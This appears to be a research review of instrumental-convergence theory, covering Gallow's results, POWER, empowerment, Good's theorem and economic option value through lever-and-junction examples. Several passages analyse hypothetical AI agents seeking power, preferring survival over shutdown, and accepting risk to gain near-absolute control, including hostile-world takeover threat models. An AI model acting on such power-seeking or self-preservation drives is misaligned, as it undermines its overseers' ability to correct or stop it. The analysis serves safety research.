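Commenters on the draft mostly objected to the third condition, independence. Similar worlds usually have similar values, so learning the value of one should tell us something about the others. One commenter suggested a Gaussian process, a standard way of drawing random functions in which nearby inputs get similar outputs. In the two-lever example, this would make both effects smaller. If x and y are almost equally good, the blind agent loses little by averaging them, and the sighted agent gains little by choosing between them. As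 x and y become more alike, both agents' shares approach 1/3.

Independence also affects the most detailed objection. The commenter who had proposed the technology example argued that Gallow's pairwise result compares complete plans when it should compare first steps. For example, an agent that makes a million small edits to the state of the world could spend its first step on better technology, which makes every later edit ten times as large. Nothing is random, and the number of available actions never changes, so neither of Gallow's biases applies. Almost all of the best plans could still begin with technology, even though any particular plan that does so is as likely to be better than any particular plan that doesn't as it is to be worse.

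The logical point is right, and the original example illustrates it. With the lamp on and one dead end, going to the junction and getting x is better than going to the dead end for half of goals. The same is true of going to the junction and getting y, but going to the junction is the best first step for two thirds of goals. Gallow's treatment of the prizes also counts first steps, so the distinction isn't entirely missing from the published paper.

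The technology example works only if similar worlds have similar values. Both first steps lead to equally many histories, so if every history had an independent value, as Gallow assumes, each step would be best half the time. Larger edits help because they reach more varied states, and more varied states include better ones only if similar states are worth roughly the same. The commenter acknowledged that the result depends on the distribution of desires. Independence is hard to defend for real goals, which seems a good reason to doubt that Gallow's results cover technology and resources.

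In response to a similar criticism, Gallow said that the assumptions about rational choice are standard, and that anyone who objects to the distribution should say which one gives meaning to the claim that an unknown agent will probably seek power. Another commenter answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that real training procedures produce. Using that distribution would replace both Gallow's results and the opposing ones with an empirical question.

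### Chance that is resolved in time

The main reply to the argument from averaging is that an agent can often look before it chooses. A blind agent at the junction has to accept a gamble, but an agent with a perfect lamp doesn't, even if a coin flip set the bit and the agent knew nothing about the bit when it chose a door. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* explains more generally that free information never removes any of the lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can ignore the information.

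How much the agent regains depends on when it learns the bit and how it can use that information. This table shows the share of goals for which the junction is best, with two dead ends and uniform rewards.

| Levers at the junction | Bit seen before choosing a door | Bit seen inside the junction | Bit never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever, which leads to x or y depending on the bit | 1/3 | 7/24 | 7/24 |
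| Two levers, where the bit determines which leads to x and which to y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/24 |
| Two levers, where the bit determines whether they lead to x1 and x2 or to y1 and y2 | 1/2 | 17/36 | 49/120 |

In the first row, seeing the bit inside the junction is useless because there is only one lever to pull. Seeing it earlier removes the gamble, since the agent can choose a dead end if the lever leads somewhere bad. In the second row, the agent can fully compensate for the bit by changing levers, so a lamp inside the junction is as good as one outside. In the third row, the agent can choose the better outcome from the pair it is offered but can't choose the pair, so some averaging remains.

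The third row also describes an agent with a perfect lamp in the original junction if its goals concern observation histories, which include the lamp's reading. Gallow's complete worlds also include the reading, so on that view the junction's share is 17/36, or about 47%, rather than 1/2, even when the agent sees perfectly inside it. This is still far more than the blind agent's 29% and well above an even share.

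The reply therefore limits Gallow's result without refuting it. Averaging counts against an option only to the extent that the agent will still be uncertain when it has to act, or won't be able to act on what it learns. The reply also casts doubt on Gallow's suggestion that an agent leaves more to chance by improving its own cognition, because it can't foresee what it will later choose. For goals about x and y, a better lamp makes the result of each plan more predictable, even though the agent may not know which lever it will pull. A plan to get y succeeds with probability 0.5 in the dark and 0.9 with a lamp of that accuracy.

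### Later replies

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a different conclusion about survival because it counts outcomes differently. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others as well, so survival never reduces its options. The paper acknowledges some idealisation here. Gallow treats a world where Sia is alive but idle as different from one where Sia is dead, and Sia might strongly prefer either.

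The same disagreement would arise if the junction had an extra, labelled lever leading to d. If d is the same outcome by either route, no goal makes the first dead end strictly better than the junction, even in the dark. If reaching d through the junction counts as a separate outcome with its own random value, the dead end can still be better. Most goals people would give a machine probably don't distinguish between the two routes, which favours treating d as one outcome, but a goal that penalises delay or effort would distinguish between them.

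*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues from the content of the goal rather than from random goals, and accepts that Gallow found no bias towards self-preservation. If a goal requires the agent to operate for some length of time, shutting the agent down early makes the goal less achievable by definition. The argument is sound for such goals, but it doesn't show how common they are or whether an agent would accept a gamble to stay on.

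Others would keep the goals unknown but assume more about the environment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), responding to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, accept that Gallow's results undermine some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence if we know nothing about an AI's goals. But they suggest that AI systems may face hostile conditions, where people constantly replace them with better models and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for power or self-preservation would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. In the door example, hostile conditions make the dead ends worse. If the rewards of d and e are uniform between 0 and 1/2 while x and y stay as they were, the blind junction is best for 3/4 of goals, despite the averaging.

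Gallow's two biases no longer conflict when an agent can obtain nearly complete control. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that ability has every option and doesn't have to leave anything to chance. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents would accept some risk to get it unless they already expected to do very well without it. But in a world with many powerful agents, seeking power usually carries serious risks and closes off some good options, such as a quiet private life. In that world, knowing that power is useful for most goals may not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

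## When does uncertainty strengthen the pull towards open options?

Uncertainty strengthens the pull towards open options when the agent expects to learn something useful before it has to commit. An agent that would have to guess today but could choose well tomorrow has a reason to wait that a fully informed agent lacks. The pull depends more on how much the agent will learn in time than on how much it doesn't know now. Economists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about forests, factories and savings, and it is less general than it first appears.

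### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can pick one of several acts now, or first make an observation that doesn't lower the payoff of any act and then pick from the same acts. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking first is never worse in expectation, and that it is better if the observation might change the agent's choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

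The proof compares two orders of maximising and averaging:

max over acts of [ average over observations of the act's expected utility ] ≤ average over observations of [ max over acts of the act's expected utility ]

The agent picks a single act for all observations on the left side and a separate act for each observation on the right. The right side can't be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same act every time. If x is worth 0.2 and y is worth 0.9, an agent at the two levers can expect 0.55 if it chooses without looking at the lamp and 0.9 if it looks at a perfect lamp first.

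The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and expects to go on doing both. It also assumes that making the observation uses no resources, including time, and does not affect the events on which the acts' success depends, although it will usually affect the agent's beliefs about them. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false and blames the presuppositions of the proof. In the lever example, a guard who disconnects y whenever the agent consults the lamp would violate the last assumption. An agent that looks would then get 0.2, while an agent that guesses would get 0.55 on average.

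### Information as a convergent goal

Good's theorem is about one agent with one goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* extends it to what agents with unknown goals will tend to want, by looking at the lotteries an agent can choose from. An agent that seeks information goes through a chance event and then faces the original choice, where it can choose differently depending on what it might have learned. Because the agent can also ignore what it learns, free information can only add to the lotteries available to it.

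At the junction, an agent without a lamp can only give x a probability of 1/2. A lamp that is right 75% of the time lets it choose any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, and a perfect lamp any probability from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal. When the extra lotteries make a real difference, an agent with a random goal is strictly more likely to take the information than to decline it, and it may accept some loss or risk to get it.

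This result carries over to partially observable environments much better than the theorems about permuted variants do. An agent that gains free information still has every lottery it had before, so it does no worse on any goal about outcomes, and the result doesn't require a relabelled copy of those lotteries.

An agent at the levers would give up at most (q − 1/2) × (M − m) in reward to see a lamp with accuracy q, where M is the larger of the two rewards and m the smaller. For a perfect lamp, this is 0.35 if the rewards are 0.2 and 0.9, but 0.025 if they are 0.85 and 0.9. Looking is the better choice under nearly every goal when it takes away no reward, but under many goals a modest loss is enough to make it the worse choice. The paper accepts that agents almost always give up something to get real information, and treats its result for the no-loss case as a useful idealisation.

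### Pull now or wait

The most common drawback of gathering information is delay. Suppose the agent is already at the levers. It can pull one now, or wait one step and then pull one for 0.9 times the reward. The rewards of x and y are again independent uniform draws.

If the bit is visible from the start, waiting reduces the value from M to 0.9M, so it is never better. If the bit is hidden now and the lamp comes on after one step, pulling now is worth (M + m)/2 and waiting is worth 0.9M, so waiting is better when m is less than 0.8M. For two uniform draws, the ratio of the smaller to the larger, m/M, is uniform between 0 and 1, so waiting is better for 80% of goals.

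| What the agent sees | Value of pulling now | Value of waiting | Goals that favour waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit, from the start | M | 0.9M | None |
| A signal with accuracy 0.9 now, the bit later | 0.9M + 0.1m | 0.9M | None |
| A signal with accuracy 0.8 now, the bit later | 0.8M + 0.2m | 0.9M | 50% |
| Nothing now, the bit later | 0.5M + 0.5m | 0.9M | 80% |
| Nothing now or later | 0.5M + 0.5m | 0.45M + 0.45m | None |

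Waiting has no benefit in the first and last rows, because the agent either already knows the bit or will never learn it. If the agent's current signal has accuracy q and it will see the bit with certainty after one step, the share of goals that favour waiting is (0.9 − q)/(1 − q), which falls to zero once q reaches the discount factor of 0.9. An unreliable later lamp also weakens the pull. If the agent sees nothing now and the later lamp is right 75% of the time, about 64% of goals favour waiting. If that lamp is right less than 5/9 of the time, none do.

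Waiting for the lamp gives the agent a real choice between x and y and lets it be certain of getting the one it prefers. The two biases that Gallow found, towards more choices and towards leaving less to chance, therefore both favour waiting. They conflicted when the agent had to choose in the dark.

The 80% depends on the assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed, and is not a theorem about most goals in the earlier sense. Swapping the utilities of x and y changes nothing for an agent that can't tell the levers apart, so both variants of a goal always agree. Both favour waiting, by 9 to 6, when the utilities are 10 and 2, and both favour pulling now, by 9.5 to 9, when they are 10 and 9. Squaring every reward, which spreads the two outcomes further apart in proportion, raises the share of goals that favour waiting to 89%, and taking square roots lowers it to 64%. Adding 1 to every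 reward lowers it to 45%, because the agent has just as much to gain from the right choice but loses more by delay.

The agent also has to anticipate that it will learn. Laouar and colleagues define the value of information in a POMDP as the expected return when the agent plans to use its observations minus the expected return when it plans to ignore them. For the goal with rewards of 0.2 and 0.9, these returns are 0.81 and 0.55, so the value of seeing the lamp is 0.26. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.9, both returns are 0.85 and the value is zero, because the agent pulls a lever at once and never sees the lamp. A planner that always ignores its future observations would never wait, whatever its goal.

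### Forests and cash

The economic version of this argument began with irreversible environmental decisions, such as building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the consequences should be more reluctant to take the irreversible step. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

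Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, describe a simple model of this kind, in which a planner decides how much of a forest to cut in each of two periods and can't replant. Suppose, for example, that the timber sells for 1 this year and 0.9 next year, and that the standing forest will be worth either 0 or 1.8, with equal probability. The average is 0.9, so a planner who will never learn which should cut now. A planner who will learn before next year's decision should wait, because they can then cut the forest for 0.9 if it is worth nothing and keep it for 1.8 otherwise, for an average of 1.35.

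The planner in this example is risk-neutral, so risk aversion plays no part in the result. Uncertainty alone is also not enough to make a planner keep the forest. A planner who will never learn the forest's value cuts it, as does one who knows it is worth exactly 0.9. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three conditions for this effect, and calls the value of the information gained by delaying "quasi-option value". Here it is 0.45, the difference between the value of waiting with learning (1.35) and without it (0.9).

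Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, extended the idea from land to money. They tied the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive, and used this to explain why people hold liquid assets and put off investments. They also argued, in a point Salanié and Treich repeat, that an agent that is less confident in its current beliefs gives more weight to new evidence, so it should expect its beliefs to change more. Making an agent less sure of its beliefs can therefore have the same effect as leading it to expect a better observation.

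The wait-or-commit table fits this. Half of all goals lead the agent to wait when it is 80% sure which lever leads where, and 80% of goals do when it has no idea. Uncertainty strengthens the pull towards waiting only because the lamp will come on.

### Epstein's condition

The prospect of information favours keeping options open in the forest, but not in every problem. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed when it does and when it doesn't. The model has a first choice, then a signal about an unknown quantity, then a second choice. Epstein holds the initial uncertainty fixed and asks how the best first choice changes when the signal becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense.

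Write J(a, p) for the highest expected payoff the agent can still get after making the first choice a and arriving at the belief p. Like belief POWER, J is convex in the belief, so information has a value that is never negative:

value of information after a = average of J(a, new belief) − J(a, old belief)

The value of information can depend on the first choice, and better information favours the choices after which it is worth more. Epstein's condition expresses this using the derivative of J with respect to the first choice, a. If this derivative is convex in the belief, a more informative signal raises the best a, and if it is concave, the signal lowers it. If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the signal.

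| First choice | Effect of expecting better information |
|---|---|
| Whether to take a step that also fixes the second choice | Discourages the step |
| How much farmland to pave over for good | Less paving now |
| How much equipment to order early, at a lower price than later | Smaller early order |
| How much wealth to save | More or less saving, depending on the consumer's preferences |
| How much capital to buy before hiring workers | More or less capital, depending on the technology |

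Epstein describes the result in the first row as trivial to derive, but it is the closest to the two doors. The value of a totally irreversible step doesn't depend on the signal, because the agent can't act on it, while the value of the alternative can only rise as the signal improves. Entering the dead end is such a step. As the lamp at the junction improves, the value of the junction rises for every goal that distinguishes x from y, while the value of the dead end stays the same. A better lamp can therefore change which option a goal favours from the dead end to the junction, but never the reverse. This holds for each goal individually, so it doesn't require counting variants.

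In the farmland result, information affects how much the planner should pave now only if it separates signals that would lead the planner to pave more next year from signals that would stop any further paving. Merging two signals of the same kind makes no difference to today's choice.

In the saving example, better information can raise or lower saving. A consumer spends part of a fixed sum now, invests the rest, and will learn something about future returns before deciding how much to spend next. Because spending is irreversible, better information gives the consumer a reason to save more now and keep options open. But it also improves the consumer's prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. The net effect depends on α, the consumer's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal. Better information raises saving if α is below 1, lowers it if α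 is above 1, and has no effect if α is exactly 1.

A firm can commit more now if it expects to learn more later. Suppose it buys K units of capital now, at a cost of 1 each, and hires L workers later, at a wage of 1/4. Its output is K^(1/4) × L^(1/2), and the price of its product will be 1 or 3 with equal probability. With the best number of workers, its profit before paying for capital is √K times the square of the price it expects when it hires. If it hires before learning the price, it expects a price of 2, so the profit is 4√K and the best K is 4. If it learns the price first, the average profit is (1 + 9)/2 × √K = 5√K, and the best K is 6.25. The firm buys more capital in the second case because capital makes the hiring decision more important, and the firm will know the price when it makes that decision.

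The factory example also distinguishes the effect of having less uncertainty to begin with from the effect of resolving the same uncertainty sooner, which people often confuse. The best K is 4 whether the price is known to be 2 or stays uncertain until after hiring. It changes only if the uncertainty is expected to be resolved before hiring. Epstein concludes that there is no general relationship between the two effects.

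### How robust is the irreversibility effect?

The forest argument assumes that cutting is free and replanting is impossible. Salanié and Treich instead assume that a decision can be reversed or adjusted, at a cost that rises with the size of the change. In their version of the forest problem, the prospect of learning can lead to either less cutting now or more, depending on how the curvature of the adjustment costs changes. If the costs are quadratic, it has no effect. Similarly, in their version of Jones and Ostroy's investor problem, the prospect of news doesn't affect the initial portfolio when there are ordinary transaction costs. It favours holding cash only when there are hard limits on how much of each asset the investor can own.

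They also prove that better information always pushes the first choice in the same direction only for a special class of payoff functions. In a simple climate policy model with quadratic benefits and damages, for example, a planner who expects to learn how harmful emissions are will emit more today than one who does not.

In the models that Salanié and Treich can solve, expected information favours choices that make later mistakes more harmful, because an agent that expects to be well informed worries less about making them. The factory's larger stock of capital is an example. This result is surprising because Jones and Ostroy had suggested that expected information favours flexible choices, which leave a wide range of later actions available at low cost.

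*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues, more optimistically, that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, in particular whenever the value of information rises with flexibility. The effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which matches Epstein's result for savers with a high α. This is a sensible way to state the claim, but the main task is still to check in each environment that flexibility makes information more valuable.

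The toy environments are the favourable case for power-seeking measures because their outcomes are permanent, and an agent that has pulled a lever can't pay to go back. Most things a real agent might do with money, equipment or reputation can be reversed to some degree or at some expense. For these actions, the economics doesn't support a general prediction that an agent which expects to learn will hold back.

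### When only acting brings information

All of these models assume that the agent will get new information whatever it does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and point out that Arrow and Fisher's case for postponing development depends on this assumption. It suits a planner who is waiting for somebody else's research, but not one who has to dig a mine to find out what it will yield.

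In the lever example, whether waiting is best depends on how the agent learns the bit. Suppose there are two sets of levers whose wiring depends on the same bit, the agent can use each set once, and the rewards add up. If a lamp reveals the bit after one step whatever the agent does, waiting at both sets is best for 80% of goals, for the same reason as before. If there is no lamp, but the agent sees where a lever leads immediately on pulling it, the agent learns nothing by waiting, so waiting at both sets is not best for any goal. For 80% of goals, it is then best to pull a lever in one set immediately and save the other set until the next step, when the agent knows the bit. For the other 20%, it is best to pull a lever in both sets immediately.

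The agent may even take an irreversible gamble that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose each set has a safe exit to d, and d is worth 0.6, x 0.2 and y 0.9. With only one set, the agent takes the exit, because a blind pull is worth 0.55. With two sets, taking both exits is worth 1.2, while a blind pull followed by an informed one is worth 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.36. Compared with taking the exits, the agent loses 0.05 on the first pull but gains 0.21 on the second.

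Learning by acting reverses the pull towards open options where the agent experiments, but preserves it where the agent can use the result. An agent with no decisions left after an irreversible choice gains nothing from what that choice reveals. In POMDPs, observations generally depend on the action just taken, so learning by acting is the normal case and learning independently of one's actions is a special case.

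Some actions reveal the state without committing the agent to anything. The standard example is listening at the doors in the tiger puzzle, which an ideal agent will do whenever the information is worth more than the delay. Practical planners can fail to gather such information. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) studies POMCP, a widely used planner that estimates each action's value by simulating possible futures within a limited time. When there is a long gap between gathering information and using it, the simulations tend not to show the benefit, so the planner skips the information-gathering step. Pokharel added a bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty, and the modified planner did significantly better on a test problem set in a hallway.

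Laouar and colleagues object to a bonus of this kind because the uncertainty in a belief doesn't measure the value of information, since the same action can be best under very different beliefs. Wei analyses agents whose objective includes a reward for information and finds that the reward can make up for a failure to plan for future learning, but may also distract the agent from its task. An actual agent's pull towards information could therefore be weaker or stronger than Good's theorem implies, depending on the agent's design.

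### Preference for flexibility

POWER has a close relative in economics that is more than forty years older than the power-seeking theorems. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. Someone with a preference for flexibility never ranks a menu below a smaller menu contained in it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. A person who always knew what they would want could never have that strict preference, because the best item in the combined menu is already in one of the two. In the formula that Sadowski gives for Kreps's result, the value of a menu is

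average over future tastes of [ max over items in the menu of the item's utility under that taste ]

The value of a menu in Kreps's theory has the same form as POWER, with tastes in place of reward functions and items in place of policies. But in Kreps's theory the person choosing the menu doesn't yet know what they will want, whereas in Turner and colleagues' theory the agent knows its goal and the analyst doesn't.

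An agent that was unsure of its own goal would therefore treat POWER as its payoff. Suppose the lamp is on, and the agent learns what d, x and y are worth only after going through a door. It expects 1/2 from the dead end and 2/3 from the junction, so it always enters the junction. If it knew its goal from the start, it would enter the junction for only two thirds of goals. The same uncertainty also changes the choice between waiting and committing. If the bit is visible but the agent will learn its goal only after one step, pulling a lever now is worth 1/2 on average and waiting is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, so the agent waits, whereas an agent that knew its goal would pull a lever immediately.

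Most later work on menus has kept to uncertain tastes. Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014), in *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, hold tastes fixed and let beliefs change. The items on the menu are now acts whose payoff depends on a hidden state, and the value of a menu is

average over future beliefs of [ max over acts in the menu of the act's expected utility under that belief ]

They illustrate this with two possible states and three acts. One act pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another does the opposite, and a safe act pays 3/4 in both. Someone who expects no signal and thinks the states equally likely gains nothing from adding the two bets to the safe act. Someone who expects a sufficiently accurate signal values having all three acts more than having the safe act alone. Someone who is certain of learning the state doesn't need the safe act, because one of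 the bets will pay 1.

| Quantity | Averages the best choice over | Who lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps's value of a menu | Future tastes | The agent |
| Dillenberger and colleagues' value of a menu | Future beliefs | The agent |
| POWER | Goals | The analyst |
| Belief POWER | Goals and future beliefs | The analyst about the goal, the agent about the state |

The junction offers a choice between two levers. For a fixed goal, its value is an average over the beliefs the lamp might produce. The junction's belief POWER is the average of that value over goals.

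Distinguishing the two averages matters when interpreting behaviour. Dillenberger and colleagues prove that one person has a stronger preference for flexibility than another exactly when the first person's possible later beliefs are more spread out around the same average. An observer can therefore infer from people's choices how much they expect to learn. In their example, an employee can accept company stock with or without a ban on selling it before the next public announcement. If the employee expects only public news, the right to sell early is worth nothing. An employee who insists on that right may be expecting private information.

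The observer can make the inference only if they know what the person values. Otherwise, the person might be willing to give something up for open options because they expect to learn more about the world, because they are unsure what their future goals will be, or because they have a settled goal that happens to be easier to reach from the junction. The theorems about most goals describe only the last case, and a single choice of door would look the same in all three.

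## What happens to empowerment when sensors are incomplete?

Incomplete sensors usually reduce an agent's empowerment, but the size of the loss depends on which sensors are missing and when the agent would have used them. An agent that can't observe the state before it acts may have no empowerment over the outcome. If it observes the state afterwards, the standard calculation can give it maximum empowerment again, even though it is no better at achieving its goals. Empowerment and POWER therefore differ more in partially observable environments than in fully observable ones.

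### Information from actuators to sensors

Empowerment comes from information theory, which expresses uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time has 0.81 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

where H is entropy. If X is the input to a communication channel and Y is the output, the mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the highest value that any choice of frequencies can achieve. For example, a telegraph that flips one binary symbol in four has a capacity of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits per symbol.

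Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actuators to its own sensors at a later time:

empowerment = the maximum, over probability distributions on action sequences, of I(action sequence; later sensor reading)

The agent doesn't have to act randomly. The distribution is only a device for finding out how much influence its actions could have.

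*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) motivates the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment tries to capture this without a list of goals, so it needs no distribution over reward functions. It measures both how much the agent controls and how much of that control it can perceive, so a lever whose effects never reach the agent's sensors adds nothing to its empowerment. The definition therefore already covers partial observation, whereas POWER has to be extended to do so.

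In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. The dead end in the two-lever example leads to one reading, so its empowerment is 0 bits. The junction leads to two readings if the agent can see the bit, so its empowerment is then 1 bit. Eight labelled levers with different outcomes would give 3 bits.

### Averaging over the hidden bit

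Salge and colleagues distinguish three versions of empowerment by what the agent knows about the state of the world. An agent that knows the state has a separate capacity in each state, and its score is the average of these. An agent that recognises only a rough context, such as being north or south of a landmark, has to mix together all the states in that context before working out its capacity. An agent that knows nothing mixes all the states. The three scores always come in the same order:

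context-free empowerment ≤ contextual empowerment ≤ state-dependent empowerment

At the junction, empowerment is 1 bit if the agent sees the hidden bit, because each lever then leads to a known outcome. It falls to 0.19 bits if the agent sees only a lamp that is right 75% of the time. The chosen lever then leads to the likelier outcome three times in four, so the channel is the same as the telegraph that flips one symbol in four. If the agent sees neither, empowerment is 0, because on average the outcome doesn't depend on which lever it pulls. Each value of the hidden bit gives a perfect channel, but the two channels are opposites and cancel out.

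To see why mixing can never help, let A be the agent's actions, S the sensor reading and R the hidden state. Showing R to whoever reads the sensor can't reduce what they learn about the actions. And because the agent acted without knowing R, R by itself carries no information about A. It follows that

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; S and R) = the average over states r of I(A; S) in state r

Each term in that average is at most the capacity in its own state, so the capacity of the mixture is at most the average of the capacities. Likewise, belief POWER is at most the average POWER of the possible states.

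The two measures nevertheless respond very differently to a better lamp.

| Accuracy of the lamp (q) | Empowerment over the outcome (bits) | Belief POWER of the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.503 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.583 |
| 0.90 | 0.531 | 0.633 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.667 |

A lamp with an accuracy of 0.75 provides half of the possible gain in belief POWER but only 19% of the possible gain in empowerment. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which is the rate at which someone could send reliable messages by using the channel many times, and a channel that is barely better than chance needs an enormous number of repetitions. An agent that pulls a lever once benefits from every small improvement in its odds, even if the lamp is unreliable.

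### A lamp that comes on too late

Suppose the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Its sensors then have no effect on what happens to the world, so better sensors leave the channel from actions to the final state exactly as it was. They can change only how much of that state the agent sees. If the actions affect the reading only by way of the state, then

I(actions; reading) ≤ I(actions; state)

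*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft about agents that sense and act through imperfect interfaces, uses the data-processing inequality to show that an agent's empowerment over observations can't exceed its empowerment over states. The gap between them is at most the largest uncertainty about the state that could remain after a sensor reading. Empowerment over observations can exceed empowerment over states if the agent can write directly to its own sensors. For example, a robot that scribbles on its camera lens can produce many different readings without changing anything in the room.

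In the two-lever example, the full final state includes both the bit and the outcome. An agent that pulls a lever in the dark and then sees only x or y has no empowerment over that reading, but its choice still affects the full state. If the left lever leads to x when the bit is 0, then x with a 0 means that the agent pulled the left lever, and x with a 1 means that it pulled the right one. If the lamp comes on after the pull, the agent sees both the outcome and the bit, which together always identify the lever, so the capacity is 1 bit again.

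This agent still can't steer towards x or y. For goals about those outcomes, its belief POWER is 1/2, the same as if the lamp had stayed off. A lamp that is right 75% of the time likewise contributes 0.19 bits whether it comes on before or after the pull, but it raises belief POWER to 7/12 only if it comes on before.

The difference would affect behaviour. If the lamp will come on after one step, an agent that maximises its capacity to the combined reading has no reason to wait for it, but an agent with a goal about x and y often has a reason to.

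### Policies that react

Most work on empowerment uses fixed action sequences (open-loop control). Salge and colleagues explain that this makes the calculations much simpler, and they expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. However, feedback makes a large difference when the agent can observe something useful partway through the sequence.

At the start of the two-lever example, with a perfect lamp visible only from inside the junction, an agent limited to fixed action sequences can choose between d and an even gamble on x and y. Its capacity to the final outcome is therefore 1 bit. A policy that reacts to the lamp can secure any of the three outcomes, which raises the capacity to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The data-processing argument doesn't rule out this increase, because the sensors now help determine the actions.

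There is more than one way to define empowerment with feedback, and the choice matters when information is hidden. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set out a version by Philippe Capdepuy, which replaces mutual information with directed information:

directed information from actions to observations = the sum over steps i of I(actions up to step i; observation i, given the earlier observations)

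This counts only influence that runs forwards in time. It also gives 1.58 bits in the example, but the agent doesn't need feedback to reach that score. The observations now include the lamp's reading, so the agent scores 1.58 bits even if it ignores the lamp and picks one of the three fixed plans at random. To measure what reacting to the lamp adds, we have to treat the policy as the input and the outcome as the output, a variant that Csaky mentions. Under that definition, an agent that ignores the lamp scores 0.58 bits lower.

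Feedback can add only so much. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control by how much it reduces the entropy of a system, and prove that

reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered about the system

Each bit of observation therefore lets a controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy. Their simplest example has the same structure as the junction. A controller faces a hidden bit and can either leave it alone or flip it. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither action makes it more predictable. A controller that looks first can set the bit to 0 every time, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. At the junction, a lamp with an accuracy of 0.75 supplies 0.19 bits of information about the hidden bit, and an agent that uses it to aim for y reduces the entropy of the outcome from 1 bit to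 0.81, which is the largest reduction the limit allows.

An observation changes the controller's beliefs, and a fixed action may work better on the new beliefs than on the old ones. To account for this in the bound, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, take the best reduction without feedback over all possible starting distributions. They also point out that the flip-or-leave system is perfectly controllable in the usual sense, since for any known state there is an action that leads to any desired one. This doesn't help a controller that can't see the state.

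Csaky makes the same point about agents in general. If two states that the agent can't tell apart need different actions to reach a target, the agent has no guaranteed way of reaching it, however much control it would have if it could observe the full state. The agent can still guarantee reaching a target if one action works in every state. The dead end is an example, because the action that leads there reaches d whatever the bit is. Going there requires no information and makes the outcome certain, but it leaves the agent with an empowerment of 0, so an agent can make its future predictable without having a choice of futures.

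### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Empowerment measures how distinguishable the consequences of different actions are, not how good the best of them is likely to be. Suppose the left lever leads to x1 or y1 with equal probability, and the right lever to x2 or y2. The outcome always reveals which lever the agent pulled, so the capacity is 1 bit, the same as for an agent that can choose x or y directly. But the agent with the levers can't choose the exact outcome, so with uniform rewards its belief POWER is only 37/60 (about 0.617), compared with 0.667 for the agent that can. If each lever leads to one of a hundred outcomes, belief POWER falls to about 0.516 while empowerment remains at 1 bit.

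The late lamp is an example of this. For goals that assign separate rewards to all four combinations of outcome and bit, each lever gives equal chances of two of the combinations, and belief POWER is again 0.617. So the agent does have something to choose between when its goal is about the combined reading. Most people would describe the agent's situation in terms of x and y, though, and on that description it is guessing.

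Empowerment and POWER also scale differently with the number of options. Going from 500 labelled levers to 1,000 adds one bit of empowerment but only about 0.001 to POWER under uniform rewards, because the best of 500 random outcomes is already almost as good as possible.

Turner and colleagues compare empowerment with POWER for fully observed environments in an appendix to their 2021 paper. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, whereas POWER uses the agent's discount factor. In one of their environments, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as that number grows.

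They also object that empowerment ignores everything before the last step. For example, two buildings might each have a red corridor and a blue one. In the first, the red corridor leads to x and the blue one to y. In the second, the agent can reach either x or y from either corridor. Both buildings offer two possible positions after one step and two after two steps, so they have the same empowerment at every horizon. But the agent can choose its favourite corridor and its favourite outcome independently only in the second building. If the corridors also have uniform rewards and the discount factor is 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second.

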